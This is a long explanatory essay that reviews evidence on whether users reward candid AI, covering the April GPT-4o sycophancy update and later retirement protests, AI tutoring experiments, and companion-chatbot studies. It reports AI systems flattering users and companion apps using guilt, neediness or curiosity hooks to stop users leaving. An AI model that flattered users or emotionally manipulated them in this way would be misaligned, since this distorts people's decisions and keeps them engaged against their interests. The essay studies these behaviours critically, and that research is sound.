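OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including adjustments to how the model used memory and fresh data, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

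Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

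In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The quick reversal suggests that wide use can expose blatant flattery within days. It also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that people want only so much validation. But OpenAI's trial with users had not revealed this limit, perhaps because people liked other parts of the update. OpenAI then restored the earlier GPT-4o, which was not a candid assistant, so the episode is evidence that users will accept only so much flattery, but not that they want candour.

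### When subscribers lost a warmer model

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The version they wanted back no longer included the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. OpenAI (2026) explained in January that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, amid another protest, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality.

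The protesters were few compared with ChatGPT's users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts over eight months. That is nearly ten posts per account, so the volume reflects a small group posting repeatedly more than the size of the movement. Neither study could count people who cared but did not post.

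About 27% of the posts in Lai's sample expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks. Some users complained that GPT-5 was less creative. Others objected to losing their choice of model, including one who wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel."

Wu used an AI model to classify the posts and found a reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them. The most common reason was trust or a continuing relationship (37%), followed by the model's style and the quality of its responses (31%), users' rights (29%), and the lack of an equivalent alternative (28%). These figures overlap because a post could have two reasons.

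Neither study counted wanting agreement as a separate reason, and a model can be warm without being sycophantic. A writer who has spent a year learning to work with one model loses something useful when it disappears, even if its replacement is honest. GPT-4o had also been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count, so some of the attachment was probably habit. The protest is good evidence that some subscribers value warmth and continuity, but much weaker evidence that they value flattery.

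OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say which users it had counted. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted that only paying subscribers could use the model menu. If the 0.1% is a share of all users and one in twenty pays, for example, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o would have done so each day. The figure also leaves out people who liked GPT-4o but accepted the default, or who used it only once a week.

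Still, a small share of subscribers got OpenAI to restore the model within days. OpenAI also credits their feedback with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the controls for adjusting warmth. These users could protest because they knew what they had lost. A baker whose assistant gradually became less candid might never notice, and so would have no reason to complain.

### Choosing a candid style

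ChatGPT now lets people ask for something close to candour. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles in November 2025 and controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji in December. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists seven styles besides the default, including Friendly and Cynical.

These settings could be the best available evidence of revealed preference, because users choose among them in their own accounts with their own problems. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people use each one. It is also unclear how much the Candid style changes the substance of an answer, since the menu calls it a "style and tone" and a blunt answer can still contain a mistaken rent figure.

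A raw count would be hard to interpret even if the company released it. Few users may open the menu, just as few people in the phone experiment had looked for a time-limit app before researchers gave them one. A fairer test would offer the Candid style to a random half of new users during set-up and compare how many in each half still subscribed six months later. The company could also record how many people kept the style and how often they overrode it. OpenAI says the chosen style applies to every chat, but instructions during a conversation can change how the model behaves.

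### Measuring what happens later

Kirk and colleagues ask over what time horizon people prefer models trained on human preferences. Their experiment took 52 minutes on average, and participants made all their judgements in that time. OpenAI responded to the April update mainly by adding more checks before launch. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, try some models with volunteers first, and block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. These checks could catch obvious flattery, but they don't measure how users' plans turned out.

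Asking users about the same advice again four weeks later would come closer to measuring its long-term value, and a large company has enough users to do this. Suppose 60% of people who used a candid version still call its advice helpful after four weeks, compared with 57% for a flattering version. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference takes about 4,200 answers per version. If one person in ten replies, the company has to ask 42,000 people about each version.

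Getting honest and representative answers is harder. People whose plans failed may have cancelled their subscriptions or may not want to discuss the failure. Someone who quit her job because of the advice has a reason to keep believing in it. The developer could get more representative answers by following everyone in a randomised trial, including those who cancel, and more honest ones by asking about facts, such as whether the landlord's quote matched the figure in the plan.

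Delayed ratings also come too late and are too few to grade every reply, but a developer could use them to correct the immediate ratings. It would estimate how much specificity and sycophancy each add to a rating on the first evening, as Kirk and colleagues did, then repeat the estimate with ratings given four weeks later. If specificity still raised ratings but sycophancy no longer did, the developer could subtract the amount sycophancy added to the first-evening ratings before training on them.

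For some tasks, a developer could check results instead of asking for opinions, such as whether the code still ran a week later or whether a cited source existed. Each new measure would also encourage some unwanted behavior. A model rewarded for plans that survive could learn to discourage every risky plan, including a bakery that would have succeeded.

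## Whether students and schools choose tools that make learners work

Learning is the easiest to measure of the long-term benefits an assistant might offer. Like an honest review of a business plan, a tool that makes students work requires effort now and brings most of its benefit later, but a teacher can see who learned more by giving an exam without the assistant. If people will pay for any later gain, they should pay for this one because it is easier to verify.

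### Practice marks and exam marks

The best-known experiment took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) compared two mathematics tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 among nearly a thousand students. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, while others also had either a plain chatbot or a tutoring version.

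*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani and colleagues, includes the instructions for a plain chatbot and a tutoring version. The plain chatbot had to help with the problem and follow the student's requests. The tutoring version had to ask for the student's own work first and give hints, never the full solution. It also had the correct answer and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

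| Compared with textbook-only classes | Plain chatbot | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Practice marks, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam marks, without AI | 17% lower | No detectable difference |
| How well students thought they did on the exam | No detectable difference | Better |
| Exam time they would give up to have AI help | 2.2 minutes more | 3.7 minutes more |

The textbook classes averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems and 32 on the exam. Classes with the plain chatbot averaged about 42 on the practice problems and 27 on the exam, and those with the tutoring version averaged about 65 and 32.

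Students mostly used the plain chatbot to get answers. "What is the answer?" and close variants made up 31% of their opening messages. When the researchers asked the chatbot that question, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered practice marks, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on how students did on the matching exam problem, as one would expect if they copied answers without reading the explanations. Practice marks counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to copy.

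Practice marks overstate how well the tutoring version worked. It avoided the harm done by the plain chatbot, but its students did no better on the exam than those with a textbook. The tutored students thought they had done better, and students with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had done worse. Neither group could have chosen well by relying on their own sense of how much they had learned.

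The last row of the table is the closest the experiment came to measuring willingness to pay. Students valued the tutoring version more highly than others valued the plain chatbot, even though they spent 13% more time using it. But the question was hypothetical and concerned help during the exam, when students presumably wanted correct answers more than practice. They may have valued the tutoring version more only because it had the right answers, which the plain chatbot often didn't.

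### Later experiments and newer models

Plain chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the sessions allowed AI, and most students who used it chose GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students in the AI sessions scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of a class to around the 61st percentile. A week later the difference was 0.21, significant only at the 10% level. Students in the AI sessions also cheated more on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most about a fifth of the first gain. Nobody cheated on the second test.

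Contractor and Reyes attribute the gain to how students used the chatbot. In the logs, 61% of AI users had it explain things and help them work, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The 9% who only had it do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This group was probably only six or seven people, and students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Students also earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, which may have encouraged them to study.

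Experiments that assign learners a way of working provide firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that gave learners the same AI tool but steered some towards doing more of the thinking. In four, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The methods included hints instead of answers, a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In another, learners learned no more from a structured tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written advice on using the tool well led learners to paste in questions less often but did not raise their exam marks. Getting learners to do more of the thinking usually helps, but advice alone may not be enough.

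In the largest trial, which had a broader focus, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*) helped university instructors build AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied statistics, data analysis and related subjects. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term, then compared changes in marks on exams taken without AI. Marks rose by 0.32 standard deviations when analysed by student and by 0.26 when analysed by class.

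That is close to the average of 0.29 for structured human tutoring, according to a review that Contractor and Reyes cite. Most of the instructors had their tools ask for an attempt or an explanation before giving an answer, but they also built role-plays, exam practice and guides to course materials. The trial was too small to show which of these worked, so the whole gain can't be credited to extra effort by students.

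Li and colleagues think their result was better than earlier ones because the instructors knew their own classes. They did not compare the instructors' tools with centrally designed ones to test this, and the Turkish tutor produced no gain even though it also contained teachers' solutions and notes. However, the students in Li's study had the tools for a whole term, while the Turkish students had four sessions.

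It isn't clear that newer models would change these results. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, but both models are now old. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than the chatbot that was right half the time. That should raise practice marks, but if the harm comes from copying, correct answers won't remove it and could make copying more tempting. None of these experiments tested this directly by running the same lessons with an old model and a new one.

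### When the answer is one click away

The Turkish students could use only the tutor they were given. Their laptops opened directly to it, and a teacher and a technician watched to make sure they didn't switch to anything else. A student at home can choose between a tool that makes her work and one that doesn't.

Many students seem to want both help with their reasoning and quick answers. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), surveys of college students in science and engineering found that 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, also found that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

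The main commercial assistants now include a mode for people who want to work through problems themselves. ChatGPT has Study Mode, Claude has Learning Mode and Gemini has Guided Learning. In each, the assistant guides the learner step by step with questions and hints instead of starting with the solution. Learners turn the mode on themselves, and they can leave it at any time or ask the same assistant in an ordinary chat. This makes it a much weaker restraint than the phone limits described earlier. None of the three companies appears to have published how many learners use its mode or how often they leave it partway through a problem.

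*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming course at a university in Australasia where students had an AI teaching assistant that explained concepts but would not write code. Once students had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button to get the full answer. Over three tasks, 50% of the 885 students never pressed it, 36% pressed it for one or two tasks, and 14% pressed it for all three.

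Half the class therefore did not look at the answer, even though it took only one click and the instructor had said they were welcome to look. This probably overstates their restraint, since some will have solved the problems without help and others may have used ChatGPT instead. On the other hand, some of those who pressed the button were just curious. About 38% of students looked at the solution to each of two problems but only 17% at the solution to the third, so many of them seem to have decided problem by problem.

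Students who looked at all three solutions averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never looked. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to look every time. Looking at three solutions in one week's lab is very unlikely to have caused the gap in exam scores, and weaker students were more likely to get stuck. Still, the results suggest that an optional study mode will mostly attract the people who need it least. Some students said they looked because they were short of time, but those who started on the last day were no more likely to look than most of those who started earlier.

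Whether students put up with a demanding tutor also depends on how it makes them work. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 American programming students to one of four assistants, none of which would write the full solution. Two gave brief explanations, and two only asked Socratic questions. In each pair, one assistant could see the problem and the student's code, while the other could see only the chat.

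Students who used the Socratic assistant that could see their work rated it 3.53 out of 5 for helping them finish the tasks, while the other three assistants scored between 4.12 and 4.27. Students seem to have accepted an assistant that withheld the solution, even one that asked only questions because it couldn't see their work. They were less tolerant of the one that could see their mistake and replied with another question, which one user called "super rigid".

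Seven of the 30 students with that assistant (23%) said they had also used another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15% in the other groups. The difference could easily be due to chance. The overall figure of 15% is probably too low, because the researchers left out students who never used their assigned assistant, and those students may have used another chatbot instead. Most of the students who gave a reason for using another chatbot said their assigned assistant had not helped enough.

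The unpopular assistant didn't clearly teach more either. Fewer of its users could fully explain a bug they had fixed, though again the difference was not significant. But how much students like a tool can differ from how much it teaches them. Eastwood and colleagues cite one study in which students found Socratic hints slower and less helpful than other feedback, while experts rated the hints more highly. In another study they cite, a slower, Socratic tutor produced larger learning gains, especially for beginners. A developer could reasonably start with what students liked, short explanations without solutions, and add questions only where tests show they help.

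Students may ask for more work when they can see its purpose. In the 19-university trial, 1,157 students said what they disliked about the AI tools or would improve. Of these, 23% wanted harder or more varied practice questions, and 9% wanted less AI. Among students who said what they valued most, nearly half named practice and exam preparation. Only two-fifths of the students invited to the survey answered it, and keen students were probably more likely to respond. Still, students may be more willing to use a tutor that offers practice questions like those on their next exam than one that offers to improve their reasoning.

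### When a school or parent pays

Present bias makes students put off effort, but a school or parent buying an AI tutor doesn't have to do the exercises and so has no similar reason to prefer an easy product. The buyer can therefore commit the student to doing the work, a kind of commitment few people buy for themselves. An employer choosing software for its staff is in a similar position.

Families already pay for help that makes students work. In the main sample of the Turkish experiment, 62% of students had a private tutor and 25% went to a training centre outside school. Both parents were college-educated in 77% of cases, so the figures are weak evidence about families in general. They also don't show that parents would pay for a demanding chatbot when a free one also produces finished homework.

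The cost of running such a tool need not deter a school. Kapoor and colleagues spent $53 on the language model for their nine-day study, or about 6 cents per student. That excludes staff time for building the tool and writing the problems, which is probably the larger expense. The low running cost also means that a company selling a demanding tutor has to compete with instructors who can make their own.

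Buyers find it harder to tell whether the product works, because the most convenient measures can miss gains in learning or even fall when learning improves. In the 19-university trial, exam marks rose, but the researchers detected no change in course evaluations, attendance, homework completion or time spent online. The estimate for satisfaction was slightly negative. A university that based contract renewals on student ratings or logins would have had no reason to keep the tools, even though they were raising marks.

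If the Turkish school had judged the tools by homework marks, it would have been misled in a different way. It would have correctly ranked the tutoring version above the plain chatbot, but it would also have seen the plain chatbot beat the textbook by 48% when students using the chatbot were learning less. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students that gives similar reason for caution. The loss in exam marks from using AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as students without AI did just as well on the exam.

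Neither students nor teachers reliably judge how AI affects learning. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the Turkish students, including the high achievers, overrated what they had learned, while teachers tended to worry too much and dismiss the benefits. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, undergraduates who had AI learned more but rated their own knowledge no higher. Experience with AI may, however, help students estimate its effect on their scores. Students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the final test by 25.5 percentage points, while those who had been allowed it guessed 3.0. The measured effect was 3.9. A free trial that ends with a test might therefore give buyers more realistic expectations, though it might also lower what they are willing to pay.

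A school could copy Li and colleagues' design by having a random half of its classes start using the tool a term later, then comparing exams taken without AI. One school alone probably couldn't learn much. The whole-class estimate in that trial was 0.26, with a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, and it drew on 44 class-terms during the experiment and others from earlier years. With a quarter as much data, the margin would roughly double to 0.5, and a real gain of 0.26 usually couldn't be distinguished from no gain. Schools would have to pool their results or rely on an outside tester, as buyers of other credence goods do. There is little public evidence about what schools ask for when they buy AI tutors, so it is unclear how many demand exam results of any kind.

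Even a school that chooses a good AI tutor controls only part of a student's day. In class, it can supervise the tutor closely. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools where LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, drafted messages inside a mathematics platform that pupils already used. Human tutors checked each draft and approved the vast majority without changes. At home, a pupil who finds the school's AI tutor tiresome can paste the problem into another chatbot, and the school may see only a correct answer.

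Uneven use is common even when instructors have designed the tools themselves. Li and colleagues interviewed the 25 instructors in their trial who had introduced AI, and 52% said use was patchy or depended on the situation. One said that some students used the tool a lot while the rest used it once. Commercial tutors may have the same problem, but comparable public figures for products such as Khanmigo, Khan Academy's GPT-4-based tutor, are hard to find. A buyer comparing such products would need to know how many enrolled students regularly attempt problems with the tutor, because account and login counts are poor measures of this.

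Schools have an advantage over software companies because they set the marks. If homework counts only when the answer is right, a chatbot that supplies answers is more useful to a student than one that supplies hints. A school could instead give credit for a recorded attempt and an explanation, and save most of the marks for exams taken without AI. Students could fake the attempts with a second chatbot, so the school would still have to rely mainly on the supervised exam. The exam would also give students their own reason to want a more demanding chatbot, at least in the weeks when they are thinking about it.

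## Companion chatbots and wellbeing over weeks

No test shows whether months of talking to a chatbot have left someone better off, and users may not know themselves. If each conversation cheers a user up while she gradually sees less of her friends, she will probably notice the better mood long before she notices the lost contact. Researchers therefore have to follow people for weeks and compare them with others who used a different chatbot or none. Several teams have done this, some with general assistants and some with companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer friendship, romance or role-play with an artificial character.

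### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 adults in the United States, using three versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views. For the neutral version, a second pass removed validating language, which probably made it less agreeable than a default model. The challenging version, used in the last two experiments, questioned the user's reasoning.

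In the first experiment, 228 people said what support they would want when discussing a personal problem with either someone close to them or an AI. They wanted much more care (by 0.77 standard deviations) and recognition of their strengths (by 0.64) from a person, but about the same amount of practical advice from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a real problem with one of the bots. The sycophantic version was rated higher than the neutral one for the kinds of support people had wanted more from someone close, by 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for recognising their strengths, but no higher for information.

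In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then talked to one of the bots. Those who talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (0.26). If the baker felt that way, she might never show her plan to the friend who would have asked about the rent.

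The fourth experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, recruited to match the census. Three groups each had 12 conversations with one version of the bot, and a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic version than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic version also felt increasingly understood by it, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

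Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt no less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company seemed less satisfying by comparison, because these users felt almost as well understood by the bot as by the people in their lives.

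The difference in social satisfaction is only 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had registered it as an exploratory measure. The group without AI did not take the weekly surveys, so the experiment can't show whether talking to a sycophantic bot is worse for social satisfaction than talking to no bot. The three versions did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing. Three weeks of agreement seem to have done a little harm and brought no detectable lasting gain, even though users felt better after each conversation.

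### Choosing the bot that agrees

In the fifth experiment, 500 people each described a personal problem, exchanged three messages with each unlabelled version, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave objective advice.

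Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to protect users. The experiment supports this for people who know nothing about later effects, and the researchers suggest testing whether warnings would change the choice. But the result is less discouraging for a company that wants to sell a candid chatbot. Allowing for sampling error, the sycophantic version's share lies between about 50% and 59%, so nearly half of the participants preferred a bot that did not flatter them. They chose after very short conversations, and one of the two alternatives used no validating language.

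Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less flattering bot, but they were making economic decisions. The people in this experiment brought their own problems, and the alternatives offered much less support than a typical product would. Neither result shows what people would choose after a month.

### Enjoying it less and wanting it more

People usually want more of what they enjoy, but they can also want things they don't enjoy much. A gambler, for example, may keep returning to a machine that no longer gives much pleasure.

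Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that made the model more inclined to seek a relationship. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they produced five versions, from a cold, formal one to one that joked, professed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

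In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warmer versions fell and ratings of the colder ones rose. At that rate, the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions, though such trends often level off. People never rated the warmer versions significantly more helpful. First impressions therefore exaggerated how much people would enjoy this behaviour later, which is encouraging for developers whose products seem plain at first.

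Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on average, and their sadness rose faster over the month. Afterwards they also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. The feeling of being understood declined with all versions, but faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this feeling grew in their study, perhaps because their chatbot agreed with people about personal problems, while this one behaved like a would-be friend.

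Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. At the end, they could take extra time to say goodbye to it, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a parallel study who had talked to a model only once. But on average, users of the warmer versions were no more likely to say goodbye than users of the colder ones.

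Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their enjoyment fell while their sadness at parting from the chatbot rose. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 28% would have shown both trends if the two were unrelated (sadness rose for about 68% of participants and enjoyment fell for about 41%). The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence that its behaviour matters. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when the relationship-seeking versions were combined with emotional conversations and the colder ones with political discussions.

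A month with the warmer versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was very small. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those assigned to discuss politics, but about as well off as people who had talked to a model only once.

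People found the moderately warm version most engaging, and it produced the most attachment. They disliked the warmest version. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less relationship-seeking than the most popular version, and models had been moving towards that version's level since 2023. A developer that followed users' ratings could therefore increase attachment without intending to.

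### Whether company helps

In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. The benefit seemed to depend mainly on whether the bot made people feel heard. People also underestimated how much a companion would help them, so some who would benefit may never try one.

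A longer study comparing a chatbot with human company was less favourable to the chatbot. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, describes an experiment the university led with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The bot did improve students' mood compared with journaling.

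When the studies measured loneliness may explain much of the disagreement. De Freitas's team measured it before and after people talked to the companion, while the Canadian researchers compared scores from before the study and on day 15. A conversation may ease loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone generally feels. The two studies also recruited different people, and students have plenty of others to talk to. The Canadian researchers suggest that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

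After the two weeks, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with the chatbot and then the journal writers. People were therefore most likely to continue the activity that had helped them most, a hopeful sign that people can stay with what benefits them. However, the researchers had already done the difficult work of finding partners for the students.

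Companion chatbots do not always form strong habits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

In a larger trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so few seem to have found it hard to stop. On average, they ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or outside events might explain both changes.

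Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But people chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk more. Participants randomly assigned an expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text. For the same amount of use, the voice users were less lonely and less dependent than the text users, though these advantages faded among heavy users. So a design that attracts more use doesn't necessarily cause more dependence.

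Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and about a year later reached 439 of them again, 108 of whom had stopped using it. People who had made the app a bigger part of their daily lives at the first survey were more likely to have stayed, but using it for companionship or confiding in it did not predict staying. People who remained more engaged had slightly lower wellbeing, and the researchers linked this mainly to spending less time with others in person.

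The associations are small, and nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not answer the second survey. Zhang and colleagues also measured later use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so people may have used the app more because they had become lonelier. Still, nothing in the study suggests that the customers who stay benefit most.

### What a renewal can mean

Paid companion apps look like a good but imperfect test of whether customers reward products that improve their lives. Customers pay for company and use the apps often, so they have many chances to judge them, but they can also form an attachment that makes leaving painful. Replika users surveyed in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, more satisfied with the relationship, and better supported. They rated only close family members higher.

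Suppose a companion costs $15 a month and no longer gives its user anything she couldn't get by spending her evenings another way. If she left, she would miss it, a one-time loss equivalent to $30, so leaving would pay for itself in two months. But a naive user with a β of 0.4 compares losing 30 now with paying 15 now and leaving next month, which feels like losing 15 + 0.4 × 30 = 27. She renews, intending to leave next month, and then makes the same comparison again. After a year, the company's records show a loyal customer, but she has paid $180 to avoid a loss of $30.

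Many paying subscribers leave AI apps. E-Commerce Times' *AI Apps Generate Revenue but Struggle With Retention* reports figures from RevenueCat, which manages app subscriptions. AI apps turned 8.5% of free trials into paid subscriptions, compared with 5.6% for other apps, but kept only 21.1% of annual subscribers, compared with 30.7%. If everyone who converted had bought an annual plan, 1,000 trials would leave an AI app with about 18 subscribers after renewal and another app with about 17, so lower retention would nearly cancel the AI app's advantage in conversion. These figures cover all kinds of AI apps, however, and companion apps may differ. Comparable public figures for companion apps are hard to find.

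A subscriber may also stay because leaving is awkward. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found no clear information about how to unsubscribe from Linky, Replika, Paradot or HiWaifu. Every app it examined had its own virtual currency, which can leave users with a small balance they don't want to waste.

Some apps also make it harder to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having an AI model pose as a user, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, neediness, curiosity or similar pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The audit doesn't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned to produce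 them in training.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who talked to a bot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the bot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more. They stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers found no sign that they enjoyed themselves more. Other tactics kept people talking partly by making them angry. In a sample of people who replied to a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

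Some of these tactics make customers want to leave. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the bot grabbed the user by the arm and refused to let go. After the promise of one more thing, which had been the most effective tactic, it was 43, no higher than for the neutral goodbye. People recognised that message as more manipulative, but apparently didn't mind enough to leave. They were reacting to a single imagined exchange, though, and the same tactic might become irritating after a month.

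The sixth app, Flourish, never used such pressure. It focuses on mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It sold no premium extras at the time. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave when they want to, but it doesn't show that a company can make good money that way.

### Telling endorsement from dependence

Some people may have good reasons to keep using a companion chatbot. A nurse who works nights, for example, might get home when her friends are asleep and find that half an hour of conversation with a chatbot helps her unwind. She knows it is software and still sees her friends at weekends. The pleasure of that half-hour is part of her long-term interest, even if it never raises her score on a wellbeing scale. An average effect of zero is also compatible with gains for people like her and losses for others.

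Frequent use alone doesn't show that someone has a problem. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) point to better signs, which are loss of control, harmful consequences and the displacement of activities the person values. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI model had classified as relevant to teenagers. People said companions comforted them and let them rehearse difficult conversations, but also described using them at the expense of sleep, schoolwork or friendships. The researchers searched for accounts of overreliance, so the posts can't show how common it is.

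Distress at losing a companion chatbot is poor evidence of whether users endorse or regret their attachment, because people also miss friends who are good for them. The protests over GPT-4o's retirement would have looked much the same in either case. A better study would recruit paying subscribers, have them make several real choices about the app, and pay a randomly chosen half to stop using it for four weeks.

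| What the study would measure | Expected if the user endorses the companion | Expected if present bias or attachment keeps her |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal chosen a month ahead and again on the day | The same choice both times | Cancels in advance, then renews on the day |
| Free limits on her own use | Little interest | Sets limits that restrict her |
| Wellbeing and social contact during the break | Worse than for those who kept the app | No worse, or better, after the first days |
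| Bid for the app after the break | About the same as before | Lower than before |

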